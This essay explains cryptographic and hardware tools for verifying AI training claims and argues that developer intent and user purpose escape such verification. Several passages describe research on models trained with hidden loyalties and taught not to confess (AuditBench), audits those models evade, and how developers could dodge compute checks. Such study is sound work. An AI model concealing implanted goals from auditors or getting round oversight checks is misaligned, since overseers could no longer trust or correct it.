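# Why developer intent and downstream model use resist privacy-preserving verification

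## What can privacy-preserving verification prove about an AI model?

Privacy-preserving verification means checking a claim about data, code or a computation without seeing the private material. In AI governance, the prover is the party whose conduct is in question, usually a company that trains large models. The verifier is a regulator, an outside auditor or possibly a rival state. A typical claim is that a model took fewer than a certain number of arithmetic operations to train, or that the model answering a customer's request is the one the auditors tested. At present, verifiers mostly take the developer's word for such claims. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ training operations for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and enforcement relies on developers' own reports, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI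 training is possible* (2026).

Privacy-preserving verification uses tools from cryptography and secure hardware to establish facts about computations. A developer's intentions for a model and its customers' later use of it do not seem to be facts of this kind. Determining whether the tools really cannot verify them is harder and requires a fairly exact understanding of what the tools can do.

### Why an inspector should not see everything

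An inspector could examine a model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model), training data, code and logs of customers' requests, but the weights are a file, and anyone who copies it has the product. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, warns that careless verification could leak secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate information and power. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) adds that a human inspector sees more than the job requires and remembers it afterwards. A program can avoid this problem because both sides can read every byte of it in advance and check that it passes on only the agreed result.

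In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues describe four problems with sharing information. The recipient can copy it and pass it on. The relevant fact usually comes bundled with others, as when a barman checks a driving licence for the holder's age and also learns their address. The sender may have edited the information first. A trusted third party can deal with these three problems, but it then knows more than anyone else, and somebody has to oversee it.

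Bluemke and colleagues describe an approach called structured transparency. The parties first agree on who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it, then build a system that releases only that information. The system keeps the inputs private and prevents anyone from inferring them from the output. It also lets each side check that the inputs are genuine and that the computation ran correctly. Control over who may change the arrangement later is called flow governance. The approach requires the parties to agree on a question that a computation can answer.

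*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes an early working case. In 2023 the Christchurch Call, an initiative against extremist content online, and the nonprofit OpenMined let outside researchers study the effects of algorithms on the French video platform Dailymotion without seeing the viewing data they analyzed.

Verifiers also have information to protect. Harack notes that a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and a developer who has read the questions can train a model to pass the test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect evaluators' privacy particularly badly.

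### The tools, and what each one asks people to trust

A commitment is a short fingerprint of a file, which the prover publishes before anyone asks questions. The prover computes it with a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a string of fixed length. The function is designed so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. For a large file, the prover cuts the data into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one remains, called the Merkle root. To reveal one block out of a billion, the prover hands over that block and about thirty other hashes, and the verifier recomputes the root. The verifier has to trust the hash function, which is a modest assumption. But a commitment only fixes the contents of a file, so a developer can commit to one dataset and train on another.

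A zero-knowledge proof can close that gap, because it shows that a stated relation holds between hidden values. It can show, for example, that the committed weights produce a given output from a given input. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the usual method. The prover rewrites the computation as a very long list of equations and convinces the verifier that it knows numbers satisfying all of them. Much of a neural network's computation consists of very large sums, and a protocol called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random number, and a prover with a false total will almost certainly fail a check. The verifier must trust the mathematics and make sure that the equations describe the right computation, but does not have to trust a chip maker. Proving is slow. It takes close to 15 minutes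 for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and two to four minutes for one step of a light form of fine-tuning, which is roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself.

Trusted execution environments, also called enclaves, are much faster. They are sealed areas of a chip that run code their operator cannot read or alter. Two parties inspect a program, then one sends in an encrypted model and the other sends in encrypted test questions. Only the program's result comes out. Both parties must trust the manufacturer and the design. Harack thinks current products are probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on them to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

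Attestation lets an outsider check that the sealed area ran the agreed program. The chip holds a private key and uses it to sign a statement of which code or model it has loaded. The statement is useful only if nobody has extracted the key and the verifier has examined the code or model named in it. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) presents a prototype that runs safety benchmarks on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 inside such environments. In the full scheme, the signed results go to a public registry, where users can check that the model they are using passed.

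The most direct method is to repeat part of the training. The developer saves snapshots of the weights during training, the verifier picks a few stretches at random, and somebody repeats the training between two snapshots to see whether the same weights come out. Xia and colleagues class this as low-overhead, with statistical rather than cryptographic guarantees. But whoever repeats the training needs the weights and the data, so the privacy problem remains. Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes that the verifier hold only signed hashes of what ran on the machines. On request, the prover would feed random samples of the real record into an isolated set of computers that releases only an answer in an agreed format. This requires trusting those computers and the guards and cameras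 around the building.

### A worked example: staying under a compute limit

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe how a developer might combine these tools to prove that a training run stayed under a compute limit. Their design covers pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data.

Before training starts, the developer publishes a single fingerprint:

h = H( H(spec) ‖ R(W₀) ‖ R(data) ‖ H(claims) )

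Here H is a hash function, R is a Merkle root, ‖ means joining strings end to end, and W₀ is the starting weights. The private specification is a machine-readable description of one complete training step, including the model's architecture, numerical precision and random seeds. The claims contain the promise at issue, a public maximum for the total number of operations.

So far this is only a signed declaration. To link it to computation on real machines, the auditor picks random positions in the committed dataset. The developer must then run one full training step on exactly those examples and prove the result in zero knowledge. The auditor picks the positions after the developer has published the fingerprint, so the developer cannot prepare the answer in advance.

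During training, the developer's chips hash six intermediate results in every layer of the network at every step and link the hashes into a chain. A dishonest developer could in principle invent a consistent chain for a computation that never took place. The auditor therefore also taps the cables between machines to fingerprint the traffic independently.

Once the developer can no longer change the chain, the auditor issues challenges by revealing a random seed, committed in advance, that determines which steps, layers and entries to check. The developer reloads the stored weights, repeats the chosen step, and proves that the sampled values match the earlier hashes and that the arithmetic is correct. If 1% of the entries in a result are wrong, the probability that a check of 4,605 random entries misses all of them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰.

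The limit itself takes almost no extra work. Each step proof carries a running total,

F(t) = F(t − 1) + f(spec, t), with F(t) ≤ F_max,

where f is the number of operations in step t. To put numbers on it, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Spread evenly over 100,000 steps, that is 3.8 × 10²⁰ per step. Under a limit of 5 × 10²⁵ the developer could produce valid proofs up to roughly step 131,500 and none after that.

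The term f is taken from the declared specification, not measured. A developer who wants to cheat must therefore train something bigger than it declared, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues examine the ways to do this. A wider model has weight tables of the wrong shape, so the first attempt to open the commitment fails. A deeper model produces gradients and traffic that do not match the declaration. Extra steps appear on the taps as more rounds of communication than the chain has entries. A developer who trains on α times the declared amount of data escapes Q random checks with probability α^(−Q), so two checks expose a tenfold excess 99% of the time, while a 10% excess takes 49 checks to expose at the same rate. They estimate that such targeted checks would cost $15,000 to $25,000 on a $100 million run.

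Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the overhead on training itself is larger, about 2 to 10%. Baker and colleagues had reported that zero-knowledge methods take around 500,000 times as much computation as training. Most of the reduction comes from proving samples of the computation instead of all of it. Most of the remaining overhead comes from making the run exactly repeatable. Computers round off after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer, and ordinary training software does not fix the order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for purpose-built chips.

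Although the protocol is a serious design, nobody has built it, and these numbers need some care. The repeatability overhead was measured, but only on a 7-billion-parameter model running on eight chips. The proving overhead is calculated from assumed speeds. The timetable depends on progress on thirteen open problems. One is severe, because no one has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the backward pass by which a network learns from its errors, for a full language model in the arithmetic that AI chips use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that a fundamental obstacle there would require redesigning the protocol.

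The design also leaves out much of current practice. It does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which send each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks. Nor does it handle reinforcement learning after pre-training or runs spread over several data centers, and its taps cannot capture traffic between chips inside one machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard support for all of these as additions to the design. For a compute limit, the reinforcement learning gap matters most, because a cap on total compute presumably has to count that phase too.

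Random checking can miss rare violations. If an auditor samples 1,000 steps out of 100,000 and 1% of the steps are false, the chance of missing all of them is about 4 in 100,000. If only one step is false, the auditor will miss it 99 times out of 100. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this "detection-grade" verification. It is good enough for claims about compute, because a developer gains nothing by hiding one step's worth of operations. Claims about data are harder to verify because a small quantity of forbidden material might fit into a handful of steps, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues concede that these claims need denser sampling.

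When everything works, an accepted proof means that the run conformed to the procedure the developer declared.

### Declared runs and hidden ones

A developer could pass all of these checks and still train a second, larger model in a building without taps. Baker and colleagues organize the problem around this possibility, dividing verification into two subgoals. A proof about a training run helps with the first, which is to verify that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules. This means checking that the developer did what it declared, and then that the declared models, data and code have the required properties. Such a proof does little for the second subgoal, which is to verify that there are no undeclared uses, either inside known data centers or in hidden ones.

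To cover both, they describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do the entire job alone:

1. Security features built into AI chips, which log what the chips do.
2. Network taps that intercept data passing between chips.
3. Analog sensors, such as power meters, that show whether the declared work accounts for all the activity in a data center.
4. Whistleblower programs.
5. Interviews with staff.
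6. National intelligence gathering.

The last three need little new technology, though how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain possible to circumvent until much more research is done. They also consider only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for months, so a small deployment of a powerful model may escape most of the layers.

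The framework covers any rule, including one about purpose or use, as long as someone can write it as a measurable property of models, data or code. A limit on military AI, for instance, might become a limit on training with weapons data. But Baker and colleagues describe the task of finding technical rules that achieve the policy goal as unsolved. Cankaya argues that the most popular candidate, a model's total training compute, reveals little about compliance with the rules states would care about, such as a ban on certain uses.

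### What developers and auditors have demonstrated

Practice has gone furthest with evaluation scores. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model of this class. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how two outside bodies, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), tested the model with unpublished prompts inside sealed chips. The evaluators never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind never saw the prompts or the answers. The chips were in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators' secrecy depended on the seal keeping out Google, which ran the building.

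Until then, the evidence was weaker than some accounts suggested. Harack wrote in April 2026 that the approach piloted by OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic could work at scale "today". But OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* reports that the pilot used public test data and an open model, GPT-2, in place of Anthropic's, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

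Cryptography can also support this kind of claim. In the *zkLLMPoT* protocol (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer first commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test material, and the developer proves the score. This order prevents the developer from tuning the model to the test. Liang and colleagues put proving time at 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, based on adding up separate timings of the main operations on artificial inputs of 512 tokens (word fragments). They caution that such a certificate covers one stated property and is not a broader guarantee of a model's safety or fitness for a particular use.

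The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a two-stage system for auditing training data. The developer first commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later request the result of a function they choose, such as a search for forbidden content. The published costs are for a network of 3.5 million parameters, many thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a version for large runs, in which a public classifier scans samples of the committed data. It would show only that the flagged share is below some threshold, not that it is zero.

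Beresford's prototype relies on hardware to verify which model is answering. Xia and colleagues list several systems that prove this cryptographically, including one for which a company reports 53 tokens per second with the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Each such proof covers one answer or one session.

| Claim | What the verifier would learn | Status in December 2026 | What the verifier must trust |
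|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used | A declared run stayed under a public limit | Proposed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have measured part of the overhead on a small cluster | The cryptography, the taps and the sampling, plus some separate check for hidden clusters |
| Data excluded | A classifier flags less than a stated share of the committed data | Demonstrated for a small network (ZkAudit); proposed for frontier runs | The classifier, and sampling dense enough to catch small additions |
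| Evaluation score | A particular model reached a score on tests its owner had not seen | Demonstrated in secure hardware on a proprietary model (OpenMined); Liang and colleagues have timed the parts of a cryptographic version | The chip maker and the enclave, or the cryptography; in both cases, the test |
| Identity of the deployed model | An answer came from the committed or audited model | Demonstrated on open models, in hardware (Beresford) and by cryptographic proof (Xia and colleagues) | The chip's signing key, or the cryptography; in both cases, the original audit |

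## Why can a proof about a training run not show what the developer intends?

Even if all the cryptography is sound and an auditor has established exactly which data, code, settings and random seeds produced a set of weights, she cannot tell whether the developer wants the model to guard hospital networks or to break into them. A short argument suggests that no better check of the same evidence would tell her.

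### The identical-record argument

The evidence in question is the training record. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, write it as

T = { D, M, (W₀, W₁, …, W*) }

Here D is the dataset in order, and M holds everything else needed to repeat the run, including the type of model, the formula that scores its errors and the random seeds. The last item is the series of saved weights, from the starting point W₀ to the finished model W*. A check is a procedure V that takes T and returns "accept" or "reject". *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) requires V to accept a true record with high probability. Choi and colleagues add that V must almost always reject a record that names a different dataset from the one the developer used.

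Both requirements concern whether T is true. The developer's purpose appears nowhere in T. It may well influence which data the developer collects, but the training software takes only D and M as inputs and would run in the same way whatever anyone hoped to do with the result. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A check is a function V(T) of the training record.
2. Two developers with different purposes can produce the same T.
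3. A function gives the same output for the same input, so V gives both developers the same verdict.
4. If the rules permit one purpose and forbid the other, that verdict is wrong for one of the two developers. So no V decides purpose.

Random sampling does not change this, since both developers then have the same chance of passing. Privacy does not cause the problem either, because the verifier in Choi and colleagues' protocol sees all the data and weights and still could not tell the two developers apart. To learn more, she needs evidence from outside T, such as contracts, internal messages or staff testimony.

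Choi and colleagues had to solve a similar problem with training data. A dishonest developer might look for a second, innocent dataset that would have led to the same final weights. To prevent this, they make the developer use a random seed to fix the starting weights and the order of the data in advance, so that each set of final weights has only one plausible training record. This method cannot tie a record to one purpose, because the developer's purpose is not an input to the computation.

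Zero-knowledge proofs have the same limit for a slightly different reason. Somebody must first write the claim as a program that returns true or false, which is easy for "The operations add up to less than 5 × 10²⁵" but not for "The developer intends only defense." The nearest substitute is a signed statement of purpose, which the developer could add to the file of claims it commits to before training. It could later prove, without revealing the file, that the file contains this statement with a valid signature. Even a flawless proof would show only that somebody with the signing key had signed the statement, not that the statement is true.

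Designers of verification hardware face the same requirement. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors the chip's inputs and outputs. This processor would issue a signed receipt for each piece of work, and software would combine the receipts into one claim, such as that a run stayed under a compute limit. To preserve privacy, the software must derive the claim from the receipts without human help. Petrie and colleagues note that this may fail when nobody can state the claim in precise technical terms.

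A separate difficulty is that T ends when training ends, and every use of the model comes later. Even if an auditor could confirm on the last day of training that the developer's managers had only good intentions, a year later the company might have new owners, or the same managers might accept a contract they had once turned down. The weights would be unchanged and the proof would still be valid. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes verification as giving guarantees about what has happened so far. Its guarantees about the future come from enforcement, meaning hardware that blocks certain operations.

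### An older version from hospitals

Computer scientists faced this problem long before large AI models became a concern. US medical privacy rules let a physician use a patient's record for certain purposes, such as treatment, so a hospital that wants to automate its audits must determine the purpose of a given use. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) presents a formal theory of how to do this. It represents a purpose as a score for each action in each situation. The auditor calculates which plans would maximize the expected score, then compares the physician's log with those plans.

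In the main example from Tschantz and colleagues, a physician takes an X-ray, which settles the diagnosis nine times out of ten. Otherwise he needs a further test, which his private practice sells. If the log shows that he sent the X-ray to his practice after it had already settled the diagnosis, the auditor can rule out treatment as his purpose, because no sensible plan for treating the patient includes that step. If the X-ray was inconclusive when he sent it, the log is consistent with both treatment and profit. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that an audit can sometimes refute a claimed purpose, but that proving compliance is "practically impossible".

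This qualifies the identical-record argument, which rules out a check that always gets purpose right but not one that catches some lies. A developer who says its model is for forecasting the weather would struggle to explain why it rewarded the model for breaking into servers. But catching a lie this way requires knowing what a sensible plan for the claimed purpose looks like. A hospital auditor has a fair idea of this, but for a general-purpose language model, almost any data is of some use for almost any purpose, so a developer can explain nearly everything in the record.

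Tschantz and colleagues are not much concerned about the gap, because a physician who passes the audit has at least done the right things, even if for the wrong reasons. That seems correct for the hospital, where the rule regulates the referral itself and a patient still gets the right test when the doctor was thinking about money. It does not carry over to AI, because a training run is only preparation for the act that matters, which happens later and is not recorded in the log.

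### Two laboratories, one model

Suppose two laboratories each train a coding model. One works for a group of hospitals and wants to find flaws in their software before anyone else does, while the other wants to find the same flaws and use them. Both need a model that can read unfamiliar code, notice mistakes in it and write a working exploit (a program that uses a flaw). The defenders need the exploit because it is the surest way to confirm that a suspected flaw is real. Both laboratories license the same text, download the same public code and reward the model for writing programs that pass their tests. If they also use the same random seeds, their training records are identical, byte for byte.

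Recent experience suggests that attackers may not need to train their model on attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model, given a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, produced working exploits 181 times. An earlier Anthropic model had managed two in several hundred attempts. The paper also reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to do this. The skill followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching flaws.

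Carlini and colleagues' method of searching for flaws is just as ambiguous. They, in effect, prompt the model to find a vulnerability in a program and ask for a bug report with a demonstration exploit. An attacker would do exactly the same, up to the point where the researchers send the report to the software's maintainers.

This is a developer's description of its own model, and it does not show that a specialist attacker would gain nothing from extra training on attacks. It does make the second premise realistic. An ordinary run for a strong coding model will serve either laboratory. Anthropic made the April release defensive by giving the model only to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers, and a training record does not include a list of recipients.

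The ambiguity remains when the model is running. Petrie and colleagues use the same example of a search for vulnerabilities and point out that nothing on the chip reveals whether the person searching means to repair the flaws or exploit them. Aarne and Petrie write more generally that maliciousness "is not an intrinsic property of the computation itself". They consider letting a trusted third party supply the missing context, but observe that this party would gain considerable power over what other people could do with their chips.

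David Dalrymple, who developed the original idea, wanted chips that would enforce an agreed set of rules by themselves, so that no authority needed to know who owned a chip or where it was. He and his co-authors still advocate the technology, but they now think this is probably infeasible, at least at first, partly because nobody can observe malicious intent on a chip. They write that once a policy goal depends on something that cannot be observed on the chip, somebody has to share at least some information with an authority.

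### What traces of purpose does a record contain?

Real laboratories will rarely produce identical records, because people with different aims tend to make different choices, and some of those choices are recorded in T.

The training data is the obvious place to look for signs of intent. Choi and colleagues suggest that an auditor can target her tests better if she knows what a model was trained on, such as texts on writing exploits. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that an AI monitor reading samples of the training data could identify the examples used to implant a loyalty that tests of the finished model mostly missed. But the search has to be thorough, because random checks can easily miss a few forbidden items.

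Reward design may be more revealing. In reinforcement learning, the developer writes a rule that scores the model's attempts at a task, and this rule shows fairly directly what the developer wanted the model to get better at. Rewarding a patch that closes a security hole suggests a defensive purpose, while rewarding a month spent in a network without setting off an alarm suggests an offensive one. Even then, security firms that test their clients' defenses want the second skill too. The auditor would have to examine the scoring rule itself. Petrie and colleagues think that chip receipts might show whether a developer used reinforcement learning at all, but doubt that knowing this alone would help much.

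Evidence about safeguards can also be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues give the example of a verifier trying to determine whether a model is open to malicious use because somebody trained its safeguards away or because the intended safeguards fell short. A complete record could settle this, since it would include any run that removed the safeguards, but it would not show why the developer removed them.

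Developers can have legitimate reasons for training runs that look malicious. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) describes a collection of 56 language models with hidden behaviors, including secret geopolitical loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. Sheshadri and colleagues built it so that researchers could practice finding such behaviors. To create some of the training conversations, they used a "helpful-only" version of Claude, one without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. They then trained the new models not to confess. Anyone who saw the record of such a run without knowing where it came from would conclude that the developer was building a treacherous model and covering it up. If a different developer had produced the same record, that conclusion might be correct.

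### How much is a trace worth?

Bayes' rule gives the value of a trace. Let H be the hypothesis that the developer has a hidden, forbidden purpose. After seeing the record, the auditor should update as follows:

P(H | T) / P(not H | T) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(T | H) / P(T | not H)]

The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely this record is if the developer has the hidden purpose than if it does not. Suppose the auditor starts with a 10% suspicion, or odds of 1 to 9. If T is equally likely under both purposes, as with the two laboratories, the ratio is 1 and her suspicion stays at 10%. If T is three times as likely under the hidden purpose, the odds become 3 to 9 and her suspicion rises to 25%.

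A rise from 10% to 25% is a good reason to ask more questions, but hardly a reason to shut anyone down. The auditor needs a likelihood ratio of 9 to reach 50% and 81 to reach 90%. Two traces, each with a ratio of 3, would get her to 50% only if they are independent. Attack-related data and a reward for attacks usually come from the same decision, so the second trace adds less evidence than the first.

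Not finding suspicious data changes a verifier's suspicion even less than finding it does. Suppose a certain kind of data appears in 30% of training runs with a hidden purpose and 10% of innocent ones. If she starts with a 10% suspicion, finding the data triples the odds of a hidden purpose and raises her suspicion to 25%. Not finding it multiplies the odds by 70/90, which lowers her suspicion only to about 8%.

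These figures assume that developers don't change their behavior in response to the check. A developer who expects it will choose a record that reveals nothing about their purpose. If half of the developers who would have left the trace now avoid it, the trace appears in 15% of runs with a hidden purpose, the ratio drops to 1.5, and finding the trace raises a 10% suspicion only to about 14%. Ideally, a careful developer would leave the trace exactly as often as innocent developers do, so that it provides no evidence about the developer's purpose.

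Shavit notes that the developer has to commit to its record before it knows how the verifier will test it, which gives the verifier an advantage. But this advantage is greatest against a developer with something in its record to disguise, and the second laboratory's record of an ordinary coding run contains nothing to disguise.

A laboratory that conceals its intent by giving up specialized training on attacks may also end up with a model that is worse at them. How much worse is an empirical question, and experience with Mythos Preview suggests that the difference might be modest. The developer could also do the incriminating part somewhere else, since the work that reveals most about purpose often needs the fewest chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that getting around rules on developing large models would take many compromised chips, while a few would be enough to break rules on fine-tuning,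 the short extra training that adapts a finished model.

### Intent, trained goals and capability

So far "purpose" has meant what the people in charge intend. This is easy to confuse with two other things that auditors want to know about a model.

Capability is what the model can do, such as finding flaws in software. Trained goals are what the model tends to pursue or favor when it acts, whether or not anyone asked it to. Both are properties of the weights and stay the same whoever owns them. Developer intent is a property of people, and it can change while the weights stay the same.

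A model's goals don't reliably show what its developer intends. A well-meaning developer can accidentally produce a model with bad goals, and a developer with bad intentions may not need the model to have any particular goals. A laboratory planning an attack, for example, only wants a competent model that follows instructions, and even a perfect method of reading the model's goals would find nothing wrong with it.

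The identical-record argument does not apply to a model's trained goals. Two copies of the same weights have the same goals, so in principle a function of the weights could identify those goals. If a program could do this reliably, a developer could run it inside a sealed chip or prove its result in zero knowledge. But nobody has such a program, and current methods for identifying a model's goals work only in some cases.

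The AuditBench results give some idea of how unreliably audits detect hidden behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted 14 behaviors in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, using two training methods and two ways of teaching the model not to disclose them. An AI investigator then questioned each model, and a run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% with the best tool, in which another model writes many varied passages for the suspect model to continue.

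Results varied widely with how the researchers had trained the model. When they had implanted the behavior by training on documents describing it, the investigator found it more than 80% of the time with the best tool. When they had used example conversations and the tougher form of concealment training, the tool's advantage largely disappeared. Tools that look inside the model did not do better overall than the best conversational ones, and one of them, meant to push the model toward honesty, reduced the success rate to 22.3%. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so a stronger one might well do better. But a developer trying to hide a behavior might also conceal it better than researchers building a benchmark.

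The document that a developer trains its model to follow might be an easier target for verification. This document, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls a model spec, describes how the model should behave. Petrie and colleagues think it may be possible to verify which goals a developer trained a model to follow, but somewhat difficult at present, because models may not have precisely defined goals. It may be more practical to verify that the developer trained the model in a particular way to follow a particular constitution. They believe the chips could supply the necessary information, but they describe how to do the verification, particularly without exposing the developer's secrets, as an open problem.

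Even a solution would show only that the developer had trained the model in a certain way with a certain text. Finding out whether the model had internalized the text would require separate testing, which could not show whether the developer was committed to it.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest a more ambitious role for such documents. States could agree on principles for their models, for instance that a model should refuse to help anyone violate an international agreement. They thought this was probably feasible for the models of the time with a few years of hard work, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones. The idea is attractive because it would make the developer's intent matter less. A developer with bad intentions could not get help from a model that reliably refuses, at least not without retraining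 it.

### Is safety a property of the model?

A broader version of the argument concerns the information a model has about its users. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the web page or the attachment, which the criminal has no reason to show the model. To avoid writing any email that might be used for phishing, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all.

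Disinformation works in a similar way. Someone who wants to mislead the public can ask a model for accurate summaries of real news stories, then add misleading context afterwards. Every summary is true, so even a model trained never to write falsehoods would write them.

The same logic applies in the identical-record argument, where the auditor's check depends only on the training record, which does not contain the developer's purpose. The model's answer likewise depends only on the request, which does not contain the user's purpose unless the user chooses to reveal it. Better training can improve how the model interprets the request, but it cannot supply information that the user left out.

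Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, where the content is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They name AI-generated child sexual abuse material and memorized copyrighted text. They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that the model cannot determine whether the subject has consented. They say developers can still decide to block all such images, because a model that refuses every request for nudity loses much less usefulness than one that refuses every request for an email.

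Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had overstated a good point. It can make sense to intervene in the model, in the surrounding system, or in the way people deploy it. Finding the best place takes skill and careful thought, and he considers blanket statements that rule out either model-level or other interventions unhelpful.

O'Keefe seems right about policy, and his case has grown stronger since 2024. At that time, Narayanan and Kapoor could still cite work suggesting that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws. That was before models like Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic restricted because of its abilities, without knowing what any particular customer would do with it. A capability can be dangerous enough to justify precautions whoever holds it, and an auditor can test for it.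 O'Keefe's reply identifies cases in which a regulator doesn't need to know the purpose, but it doesn't refute the argument about intent. In the remaining cases, which include most coding, biology and writing, the purpose still determines whether the use is acceptable.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the better evidence of purpose comes from what people do with a model over time. This evidence does not exist when training ends. Once the model is in use, a company that reviews hundreds of requests from one account has much more evidence than a model that must judge each request alone, and the company may be able to match the requests to an attack that has already happened.

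## Can a model be built so that only permitted uses are possible?

A regulator who wants to prevent attacks could ignore purpose and restrict what the model can do. If a model cannot write a working exploit, nobody can use it to write one, whatever they intend. Compliance would then depend on a property of the weights or hardware, which a developer might be able to prove. The identical-record argument does not apply here, because a model's abilities are determined by its weights.

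Removing a skill from a model blocks every use that requires it, whether permitted or forbidden. Removal therefore enforces a rule exactly only if every forbidden use needs at least one of the removed skills and no permitted use needs any of them. Work on biological weapons comes fairly close to meeting this condition, although it shares some knowledge with vaccine research. Finding flaws in software is far from meeting it, because defenders and attackers need the same skill.

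### Leaving the dangerous material out

The best evidence for removal comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on topics relevant to biological weapons. For the filtered models, they dropped every document flagged by a list of suspicious terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. On the harder of two tests of this knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

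In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) hid individual words and phrases from the model during training instead of dropping whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. The effect grew with model size, and the damage to legitimate use presumably did too. The model scored near chance on medical exam questions and lost a little biology knowledge, and one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. If medicine had been the dangerous subject, the filtering would have denied the model's help to doctors and patients as well as to poisoners.

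In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI tried removing hacking-related training material, with a much smaller effect. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during training. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in the training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, so it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

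Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

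The comparison with K3 is more informative. According to the announcement on its Kimi website, Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more training. Without the security material, this training raised the score by 47.7 points, and the security material would have added another 9.5. So about five-sixths of the combined gain came from training that Moonshot had tried to clear of hacking material. Some security material may have slipped through, and K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had already learned, so a model filtered from the start might score lower. But Anthropic had a similar experience with Mythos Preview.

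Moonshot's aim, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), was to avoid releasing weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". An auditor could test that by comparing the model with others, but it is not a promise that the model is harmless. Every user still gets a tool that succeeds on four exploits out of five. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Removing more of the model's hacking ability would have taken it away from those defenders too.

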